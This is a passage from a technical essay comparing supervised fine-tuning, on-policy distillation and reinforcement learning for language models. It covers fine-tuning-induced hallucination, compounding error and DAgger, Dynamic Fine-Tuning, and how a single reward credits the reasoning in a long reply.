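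The hypothesis looks weaker as a description of everything SFT can do. Training the attention layers on Alpaca also raised accuracy on held-out factual questions from 82 to 86 per cent. The model became better at recalling facts it already had, which is a change in capability even if it gained no new knowledge. The choice of demonstrations also affects recall, as experiments described later show.

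The same issue arises when developers imitate a stronger model. In 2023 many of them fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's replies, hoping to get something close to ChatGPT cheaply. Gudibande and colleagues argued that year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that the imitators picked up ChatGPT's style much more readily than its accuracy, so their fluent, confident replies could impress readers who didn't check them.

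Teachers have improved enormously since then, but imitating them can still make a student worse. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) used solutions by Claude, Codex and Grok to fine-tune two models that were already competent at coding. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent to between 69.3 and 74.0, depending on the teacher. The 32-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent to between 77.3 and 80.0.

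On harder competition problems, training on all three teachers' solutions cut accuracy from 5.9 to 2.9 per cent, while RL on the same problems raised it to 7.4 per cent. If the test had 68 problems, as the percentages suggest, the drop was from four solved problems to two. The fall on MBPP is better evidence because it happened with every teacher and both students.

A student gains more from imitating a teacher that does something useful the student does not. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares teachers whose recorded work at a computer's command line served as demonstrations. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the hardest to imitate, with the highest training loss, but produced the best student. Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 were easier to imitate and produced weaker students, so a low training loss is a poor reason to choose a teacher. The paper's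 explanation is that DeepSeek-V3.2 had habits the student lacked, such as systematically inspecting its surroundings. Part of the higher loss could also be entropy, because more varied behaviour in the teacher raises the minimum loss that training can reach.

### Demonstrations that go beyond what the model knows

John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley that SFT can teach a model to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out the argument in writing. Suppose a demonstration answers a factual question correctly. If the model already has the fact stored, training teaches it to answer from facts it has stored. If it doesn't, training still raises the probability of that answer. The model may just memorise the answer, which does little harm, but it may also learn the general pattern of producing a plausible name or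 date whether or not it has the correct one stored.

Accurate demonstrations can still cause this problem, because the writer may know things the model has not learned. Adding "I don't know" replies does not obviously help either. Unless the developer has found out what the model has learned, the model may learn to refuse certain kinds of question instead of refusing when it is unsure. Goldberg applies the same reasoning to imitating GPT models. The student would learn to state facts that only the teacher had learned, and to decline questions that it could answer but the teacher couldn't. He proposes RL as a remedy, since made-up answers tend to get bad scores.

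Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. One was that fine-tuning all the weights also stores the new fact, as pretraining does, so it doesn't necessarily teach the model to guess. The other was that the InstructGPT paper found fewer hallucinations after SFT than after RL. This result weakens Goldberg's argument less than it seems to, because it concerned tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a supplied text and the model's own knowledge matters little.

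Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first measured what the model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They divided the known facts into three levels, from those the model always got right to those it got right only in random samples.

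The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the highest accuracy on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had fallen sharply. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5 per cent at the earlier point and 25.8 per cent at the end. Its accuracy on the facts it had originally known best fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent over the same period.

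Training only on the most familiar facts gave an accuracy of 40.5 per cent, while training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave 43.6 per cent. This is evidence against a strict reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the choice of facts changed how well the model used its knowledge even though the format of the demonstrations was the same.

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had probably learned a habit of answering without a basis, much as Schulman had predicted. Kaplan and colleagues later found evidence that much of the damage has a different cause. They first reproduced the effect in smaller Qwen and Llama models. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points while the models learned new facts, but stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

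They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. The model knew none of them, so a general habit of guessing should have developed in both cases. After a million new facts, however, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. At 10,000 facts, names that mixed the two kinds of token gave results in between, and the damage was greater the more similar the model's internal representations of the new names were to those of real cities.

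This suggests interference, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece because the network represents the two names similarly. Ren and Sutherland had hypothesised that this kind of spillover could cause hallucinations. The experiment is good evidence for this, but it does not rule out a narrower habit. A model trained on random codes might learn to guess only when it sees a code, which questions about Milan would not reveal.

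If interference is the cause, training can limit it directly. Kaplan and colleagues froze a copy of the model after one pass through known facts, then added a penalty for moving away from that copy's output probabilities. The model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty, and its accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points. Penalising changes to the weights did not work nearly as well.

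The effect of training on new facts also depends on which known facts are in the mix. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people, each with a year of birth, year of death, university and subject of study. When every training example about one of these attributes was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the training data included some known examples of the attribute, even with the same number of new facts. In models trained on new facts, attention to the person's name in the question was weaker, and adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of it.

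These experiments mostly measure how often a model forgets answers it once had. Schulman's argument was also about questions the model could never answer, and the evidence on those supports him more. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the same way as the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in their training data. If those responses are confident answers, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently.

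Gekhman and colleagues took a training set with equal numbers of facts the model knew and facts it didn't, and changed the answer for every unknown fact to "I don't know". A model trained on the original data answered every question and, at its best, got 43.0 per cent right. The model trained on the changed data answered 58.7 per cent of the questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Per 100 questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36, but wrong ones fell from 57 to about 22. Accuracy on the questions it answered also held steady after 50 passes through the training data. The method requires testing each fact on the model being trained, and the resulting labels may be wrong for any other model.

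## How errors build up when the model continues its own text

During SFT, teacher forcing gives the model the demonstrator's words to continue, but in use it has to continue its own. If it drops a minus sign on the second line of a long equation, it has no example of how to catch the mistake, because the demonstrators did not drop the sign and the training data contains no third line that follows from the error. Pomerleau's van had the same problem at the edge of the road, because its training data came from a human driver who stayed in the lane and so never showed it how to steer back. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and the growth of mistakes that can result from it compounding error.

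Thinking Machines' October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The grandmaster plays excellent moves, but in positions a novice will rarely reach.

### A rough estimate

A popular calculation assumes that every token has the same small chance of being a fatal mistake. If that chance is 1 per cent, a 200-token reply is correct with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. If it is 0.1 per cent, the probability is $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$. But a reasoning model might write 5,000 tokens before its answer, and over that length even the lower error rate gives less than a 1 per cent chance of success. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, name Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding error is a fundamental limitation.

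But reasoning models solve competition problems with outputs thousands of tokens long, so the estimate must be too pessimistic. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can never correct one. In practice, mistakes probably cluster in the replies to hard prompts. If 10 per cent of 200-token replies contained 20 mistakes each and the other 90 per cent contained none, the average would still be two mistakes per reply.

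Recovering from mistakes makes a similar difference. Suppose the model goes off course with probability 0.01 at each token but, once off course, gets back with probability 0.1. It then spends $0.1/(0.1 + 0.01)$, or about 91 per cent, of its time on course, however long the reply. The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction, with one slip making the next more likely, so that the model gets worse as it goes on. An error rate measured on correct text doesn't show which case applies, because it doesn't measure what the model does after a mistake.

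### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the worst case is. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at a given step, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $H$ steps. Then

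$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + H^2 \epsilon$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner could make its first mistake. The other comes from the number of steps it could then get wrong, because after a mistake it may be in a situation unlike any in its training data, where nothing limits its error rate.

The theorem makes no assumption about whether mistakes are recoverable, so the bound is often far too high. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 200 steps, it allows an extra cost of 400, although the total cost of 200 steps can't exceed 200. But on some problems the growth is quadratic. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula by Kääriäinen for one of them, a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake inverts everything after it until a second mistake inverts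 it back. With an error rate of one in a thousand on correct prefixes, a chain of 200 outputs contains about 18 wrong ones on average. Doubling the length to 400 raises that to about 63.

Ross and colleagues also proved a much better bound, $J(\text{expert}) + uH\epsilon$, under two conditions. The error rate $\epsilon$ must hold in the situations the learner itself reaches, and a single wrong step must add at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. An expert driver could recover after a van drifts towards the kerb, but not after it goes over a cliff. If the expert could recover within about five steps, $u$ is about 5 and the cost grows in proportion to the length.

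### When imitation avoids the growth

Both bounds start from a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues (2024) started from the number of demonstrations instead and found that imitation with the logarithmic loss, the one SFT uses, need not get worse with length at all. As Rohatgi and colleagues state the result, a model chosen from $N$ candidates using $n$ demonstrations satisfies

$$D^2 \le \frac{2 \log (N/\delta)}{n}$$

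with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the model's distribution over whole replies lies from the expert's. If a complete reply earns a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D$ below the expert's. With $\log(N/\delta) = 50$ and 10,000 demonstrations, for example, $D$ is at most 0.1, whether replies have 20 tokens or 20,000.

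The length drops out because the logarithmic loss, summed over the tokens, is the negative log probability of the whole reply, so fitting the tokens means fitting entire replies. This is consistent with the quadratic bound because longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from. Under Foster's conditions, the error per token therefore falls roughly in proportion to $1/H$, and $H^2\epsilon$ grows only like $H$, which is a constant share of the steps.

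The conditions are demanding, though. One of the candidates must reproduce the expert exactly, training must find the candidate that makes the demonstrations most probable, and the demonstrations must be independent samples of the expert's behaviour. The set of candidates must also not become much richer as replies get longer, which is plausible when a network uses the same weights at every position.

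The first condition usually fails. A small student can't represent everything a large teacher does, and no model can exactly reproduce a demonstrator who looks up information the model never sees. For this case, Rohatgi and colleagues compared the trained model with the best available candidate. If the best candidate's squared distance from the expert is $\varepsilon^2$, training with the logarithmic loss can produce a model whose squared distance is on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$, even with unlimited data. Over 1,000 tokens, a squared distance of 0.0001 could thus become about 0.1.

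The damage stays near that level only if no candidate gives a token far less probability than the expert does. Otherwise the damage has no limit, because training rejects even an excellent candidate if it gives zero probability to something the expert occasionally writes. The always-A model in the earlier example has this problem.

Changing the per-token loss would not solve the problem, because the researchers proved that any method using such a loss has a worst-case factor of at least order $H$. A method that compares whole replies can avoid the growth in principle, but it requires an impractical optimisation. The researchers also showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can eliminate the growth entirely for one simple family of models.

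How much this matters for chatbots is an open question. The proof that every per-token method fails uses a model with separate weights for each position and an exponentially small mismatch, a setup very different from a transformer. It shows that the guarantee fails, but not that errors in a typical fine-tuned model come close to the worst case.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

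The linear bound needs a low error rate in the situations the learner reaches, so Ross and colleagues proposed training on those situations. Their algorithm, DAgger (from "dataset aggregation"), starts with ordinary demonstrations and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current learner and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new learner on everything.

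After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $H$, at least one of the learners will have an error rate, measured in the situations its own actions lead to, close to the lowest that any single policy could achieve on the collected data. The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, an assumption that suits the simple linear controllers in the experiments but not deep networks.

In one experiment, a controller trained only on a person's laps in a racing game kept falling off the track, which floats in space. More laps did not help because they were all much alike. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator had no example of what to do when pressed against one and often stayed there. DAgger added examples of what to do in that position.

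The third experiment is closer to language. A program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. It got 82 per cent of characters right without the clue, 83.6 per cent after training with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. The gain is small, probably because the previous letter is a small part of the input. A language model's input, by contrast, is largely its own text by the end of a long reply.

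DAgger's drawback is that it requires a lot of work from the expert. For a chatbot, people would have to read many half-finished bad replies and decide how each should continue.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation gives this job to another model. The student writes a reply, and the teacher reads it in a single pass and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens. In the simplest version, the training signal at token $y_t$ is

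$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3 and the update makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the signal is +1.1 and the update makes it more likely. This version uses only the sampled token, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the most common in earlier work. Other versions compare the two models' probabilities for many tokens, or for the whole vocabulary, at each position.

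Thinking Machines illustrates the signal with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but a student model with 4 billion parameters treated the question as arithmetic. The larger teacher model penalised the tokens at the start of the phrases that led the student to the wrong answer, but not the answer itself, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. The method can therefore locate a mistake in a long reply, but it measures agreement with the teacher, not whether the answer is correct.

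Averaged over the student's text, the updates reduce the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, whereas SFT reduces it in the opposite direction. The updates push the student towards continuations the teacher strongly favours, and penalise it less than SFT would for losing some of the teacher's alternatives. In the sampled-token version, the student also can't learn a token it never produces. Developers therefore usually run SFT first, so that the student's replies already resemble the teacher's.

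### Measured gains and costs

Alibaba's Qwen team compared RL with on-policy distillation, starting from a model that had already learned from a teacher's written solutions and scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. According to the figures Thinking Machines quotes, RL raised the score to 67.6 per cent using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent using 1,800.

Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment. SFT on 400,000 of another model's solutions brought an 8-billion-parameter student to 60 per cent, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70. The company estimates that further SFT would have taken 9 times as much compute as distillation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. Both figures are extrapolations, because nobody ran SFT on the 2 million prompts that the comparison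 assumes.

In another test, the company trained a model by RL and then distilled it back into the original base model. Distillation caught up with the RL-trained model in a seventh to a tenth of the training steps and, by the company's estimate, used 50 to 100 times less compute. That estimate excludes the RL run that produced the teacher, so the result shows how little compute a student needs to copy a strategy that RL has already found.

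Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison with SFT in *MOPD*, because each method they tested started from the same checkpoint. They used RL to train three specialists, one each for mathematics, following instructions and software engineering, then tried several ways of combining their skills in one student. The scores below are percentages, averaged where there were two tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Instructions | Software |
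|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 |
| Specialist teacher | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 |
| SFT on the teachers' replies | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 |
| RL on all three subjects together | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 |

SFT matched the teacher at following instructions, but in software engineering it closed only 65 per cent of the gap, while distillation closed 95 per cent. Compounding error should do the most harm in software tasks, because they involve long series of actions, each of which changes what the model sees next. But the experiment did not isolate compounding error as the cause. The differences in mathematics are too small to mean much. The teachers added almost no time to training, because they scored finished replies while the student wrote others, but they still needed hardware.

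### Several teachers for one model

Xiaomi introduced this way of combining specialists, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, with MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows good but uneven results. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above its teacher's 93.9, and its score on a software test rose from 67.8 to 73.4. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it improved only from 42.5 to 45.4, although its teacher scored 51.7. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model omits BrowseComp and the creative writing test.

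Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that have since used the method. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the full vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of comparison with twelve teachers and cites Ross and colleagues as its inspiration. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven teachers and compared probabilities only for the sampled tokens. Xiaomi's method also rewards correct answers by default, whereas Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 trained only on the teachers' scores at this stage.

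Most of these teachers are no larger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that they are usually copies of the same base model, each with extra RL in one subject.

### Models that teach themselves

In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model under different conditions. Hugging Face explains that when Cursor trained its coding model, Composer 2.5, it added a hint about the desired behaviour to the teacher's context but not to the student's. Training then moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's until the student behaved that way without the hint.

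An earlier version of a model can also serve as the teacher. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal company documents and ordinary chat. The model's accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its instruction-following score fell from 85 to 79. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83 and accuracy on the company questions to 41 per cent.

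### Where the teacher's scores become unreliable

A higher-scoring teacher is not always more useful. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the method works only when the teacher and student have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. In one experiment, teachers from the same family with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were indistinguishable to the student. Ma and colleagues found that training was stable only when the teachers descended from the same checkpoint as the student.

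Distillation can also help less than its dense signal would suggest. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for post-training, reports that distillation alone can cut the length of a student's replies by more than half without reliably changing their accuracy. The shorter replies still make the model cheaper to run.

Long replies pose a further problem. Ma and colleagues write that training on the student's own text eliminates exposure bias by construction. This is true for the student, but the teacher now has to judge text that it would not have written. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the student's text can drift so far from the teacher's that the scores become unreliable, and it proposes sampling replies from a blend of the two models. DAgger had a similar option, in which the expert took some of the steps while the learner collected data.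 In the Mario game, an expert share that halved each round increased the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,250 long.

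## How reinforcement learning uses a different signal

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own text, but the student still has a teacher to copy. RL also uses the model's own text, with a score for each finished reply in place of the teacher. In its basic form, the policy gradient, the model samples a reply $y$, a scorer gives it a reward $r$, and the update moves the weights in the direction

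$$(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for replies to that prompt. The difference $r - \bar r$ is the advantage. SFT moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the demonstrated reply. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, point out two differences between these rules. The reply comes from the model in RL and from outside in SFT, and the number in front of the gradient can be negative in RL but is always 1 in SFT.

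### Two updates on the same prompt

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C, each a single token. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the demonstrated answer is B. One SFT gradient step of size 1 on the scores of A, B and C changes them by (−0.5, +0.9, −0.4). A's score falls more than C's, although A is correct, because the size of each decrease depends only on the probability the model gave that answer.

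In this RL example, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The average reward is 0.6, so the correct answers, A and B, each have an advantage of +0.4, and the wrong answer, C, has an advantage of −0.6. Averaged over the model's sampled answers, each answer's score changes by its probability times its advantage, which is +0.2 for A, +0.04 for B and −0.24 for C.

| Answer | Before | SFT: change in score | After SFT | RL: change in score | After RL |
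|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.37 | +0.2 | 0.59 |
| B (correct, demonstrated) | 0.10 | +0.9 | 0.30 | +0.04 | 0.10 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0.31 |

Both steps raise the model's chance of being right by similar amounts, from 60 per cent to 67 with SFT and to 69 with RL. But SFT triples the probability of B, while RL leaves it almost unchanged because the model rarely samples B. If the demonstration had been C, SFT would have had the opposite effect on C's probability, but the RL update would have been the same because RL doesn't use the demonstration.

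### SFT as a policy gradient with an odd reward

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that SFT can be written as a special case of RL. Imagine sampling replies from the model and giving a reward of 1 only for an exact match with the demonstration, divided by the model's probability of that reply:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

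In the example, the model would sample B one time in ten and receive a reward of 10 each time, so B would contribute an average reward of 1 per sample. SFT gets the same result without sampling, which is useful because a model might need billions of attempts to produce one particular paragraph.

Wu and colleagues blame the division for SFT's poor generalisation, arguing that it makes the gradient excessively large when the model gives the demonstration a low probability. This overstates the problem, because the large reward occurs rarely and the average is the ordinary SFT gradient, whose entries for the scores at any position never exceed 1 in size. A fairer complaint is that SFT adjusts the model most strongly where it gives the demonstrator's choice a low probability, even if that choice is as minor as a comma.

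Their remedy is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the token weighting mentioned earlier. DFT weights each token by the model's probability for that token, rather than for the whole reply, which would be too small to work with. The update treats this weight as a constant, so it cancels the division. For a target token with probability $p$, the push on its score changes from $1 - p$ to $p(1 - p)$. A token with probability 0.01 now gets a push of about 0.01 instead of 0.99, and the largest pushes go to tokens with probabilities near 0.5.

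On the A, B, C question, DFT's update is (−0.05, +0.09, −0.04), the same as the expected RL update if only B earned a reward. DFT removes the odd weight but keeps the odd reward, which goes only to B, so it still lowers A.

### What Dynamic Fine-Tuning achieves

In the first experiments with DFT, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged each model's accuracy over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 21.3 per cent to 23.6 with SFT and to 37.2 with DFT. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.0 to 6.3 and 11.0 respectively. In another experiment, they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 140,000 of its own correct solutions, and it reached 24.0 per cent with SFT and 35.4 with DFT. GRPO, a standard RL method, reached 32.0, though with only four samples per problem.

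A later paper, *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), narrowed the claim by testing a loss essentially equivalent to DFT's on subjects the base models knew well, partly or not at all. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the target tokens an average probability of around 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medical reasoning and 0.01 in puzzles made from letters drawn with text characters. The DFT-like loss clearly outperformed SFT in mathematics and about matched it in medicine. On the puzzles, SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B from 0 to 35.2 per cent exact matches, while the DFT-like loss left it at 0.

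This makes sense given the $p(1 - p)$ factor. When a model is already competent in a subject, an improbable target token often reflects only phrasing, so ignoring it does little harm. In mathematics, dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 from the ordinary loss worked about as well as using the new loss. But when the model has no competence in a subject, the improbable tokens contain what it has to learn.

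DFT also changes the distribution that training aims for. SFT's ideal learner copies the demonstrators' proportions, but Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* that repeated, fully optimised DFT updates end with all probability on the most common demonstrated token. Each round multiplies the model's current probabilities by the demonstrators' shares. If the model starts with equal probabilities, shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent become about 97, 2 and 0.3 per cent after three rounds, the same result as sampling the demonstrators' distribution at a temperature of one third. *PriFT* (2026) describes the same feedback loop in a real model, where tokens that start out likely quickly approach a probability of 1 and many unlikely ones stay near 0.

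Some of DFT's advantage may therefore come from having an effect similar to lowering the sampling temperature. Wu and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 1, where an unsharpened model makes more random errors. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a smaller training set, and found a much smaller gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 33.9 per cent with SFT to 35.9 per cent with DFT. The share of problems with at least one correct solution in eight attempts fell from 57.5 to 49.8 per cent. With Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT lowered average accuracy from 42.7 to 36.4 per cent, and DFT brought it back only to 42.1 per cent.

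Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) finds that DFT gives a tighter lower bound on the RL objective than SFT but makes the model drift away from its reference distribution, so it adds an anchor to counter this. Hu and colleagues take the token weights from a frozen copy of the starting model that has seen the correct answer, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 42.7 per cent. But these methods change only how strongly the model imitates. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) notes that this leaves open where the remaining probability should go. However heavily a demonstration of B is weighted, it doesn't show whether A or C should get that probability.

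### Negative examples and rejection sampling

RL's scorer does supply that information, but the negative examples, the wrong replies whose probability the update pushes down, matter less than they seem to. If the update didn't subtract the average, A and B would earn 1, C would earn 0, and the update would never push directly against C. The expected change in the scores would still be (+0.2, +0.04, −0.24), because raising A and B takes probability away from C. Subtracting the average mainly makes the estimate less noisy when it is based on a few samples.

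Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on science questions with a model of 3 billion parameters. Two of the methods they compared, GRPO and a version of RL that learned only from correct samples, trained on the model's own replies. The other two were SFT and a method that contrasted outside demonstrations with another model's wrong replies. The first two behaved alike, and both learned the task with less change to the model and less damage to older skills than the other two. For this outcome, the source of the replies mattered more than the presence of negative examples, at least on one task with one small model.

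Negative examples that come from a source other than the current model can be dangerous. The log probability of a rejected reply can fall without limit, so training may keep lowering it and ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as the simple solution, equivalent to RL without the negative examples. The objective then has an upper limit, but training also tends to keep the model near the distribution that produced the data, so the model can make only limited progress before it needs fresh samples.

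RL that learns only from correct samples is rejection sampling followed by SFT, the procedure DeepSeek used to build R1's large second round of demonstrations. In the example, deleting C from the model's samples leaves 83 per cent A and 17 per cent B. One SFT step towards those shares changes the scores by (+0.33, +0.07, −0.40). This is the RL update divided by 0.6, the probability of a correct answer, so the two methods differ only in step size on this question.

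When a model trains on many questions, the step size determines which questions affect training most. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the plain policy gradient maximises the average probability $t$ of a correct answer, while rejection sampling maximises something close to $\log t$. GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, maximises something close to $\arcsin\sqrt{t}$. The multipliers on each question's update are as follows.

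| Chance of a correct answer | Plain policy gradient | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Rejection sampling favours hard questions if the developer samples long enough to find a correct answer to each one. It stays equivalent to RL only while the samples come from the current model. A developer who samples once and then trains on those samples for several passes is doing ordinary SFT on filtered data.

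### The two orders of KL divergence

The KL divergence in SFT's loss is an average over the demonstrators' replies. The opposite order, an average over the model's replies, appears in RL when developers penalise drift from the starting model $\pi_0$, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

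This kind of RL also has a target distribution, but the starting model and the reward define it, rather than demonstrators. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target probabilities of A, B and C are 76, 15 and 8 per cent.

If the model could match its target exactly, the order would not affect where training ends. When it can't, RL, like on-policy distillation, penalises the model less than SFT would for leaving out some of the target's alternatives.

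Without the penalty, every mixture of A and B receives the full reward, so the reward alone does not determine the proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient ends at the perfect policy closest to the starting model, which here means 83 per cent A and 17 per cent B. Their proof treats training as a series of exact projections, but small gradient steps on the three scores give a different result. A's score rises faster than B's because A is more probable, and by the time C has fallen to 1 per cent, A has about 96 per cent and B about 3. RL can therefore lose correct alternatives too, and it tends to lose those the model rarely gave at the start.

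### How one score credits a long reply

In a real reply the answer comes after many other tokens, perhaps thousands of tokens of written reasoning. With a reward for the final answer only, the basic policy gradient multiplies the gradient of every sampled token by the same advantage:

$$(r - \bar r)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

When reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer, it makes the whole chain of reasoning before that answer more probable, including false starts and irrelevant remarks. Nobody has to write the reasoning or grade its steps. Useful steps are reinforced more than the rest only over many samples, because they appear more often in replies that end correctly.

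*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a condition under which this works. Let $p_c$ be the share of replies with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ (no longer the penalty) the same chance for incorrect reasoning. With large groups, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of

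$$\frac{(1 - p_c)(\alpha - \beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

Suppose 30 per cent of replies reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha = 0.9$ and incorrect reasoning with probability $\beta = 0.2$. Correct reasoning then has an average advantage of about +1.0 and incorrect reasoning about −0.4, so training improves the reasoning on average. But of the 41 per cent of replies that reach the right answer, about a third use faulty reasoning, and these get the same positive advantage as sound solutions. On questions where a shortcut works more reliably than sound reasoning, $\alpha - \beta$ is negative and training favours the shortcut. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) keeps GRPO's update but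 changes the reward to cover more than the correctness of the answer.

### Whether SFT learns a reward after all

A rival reading holds that SFT was a form of reward learning all along. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it optimal. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that the SFT loss is a special case of one such method, inverse soft Q-learning. For a fine-tuned model they derive

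$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

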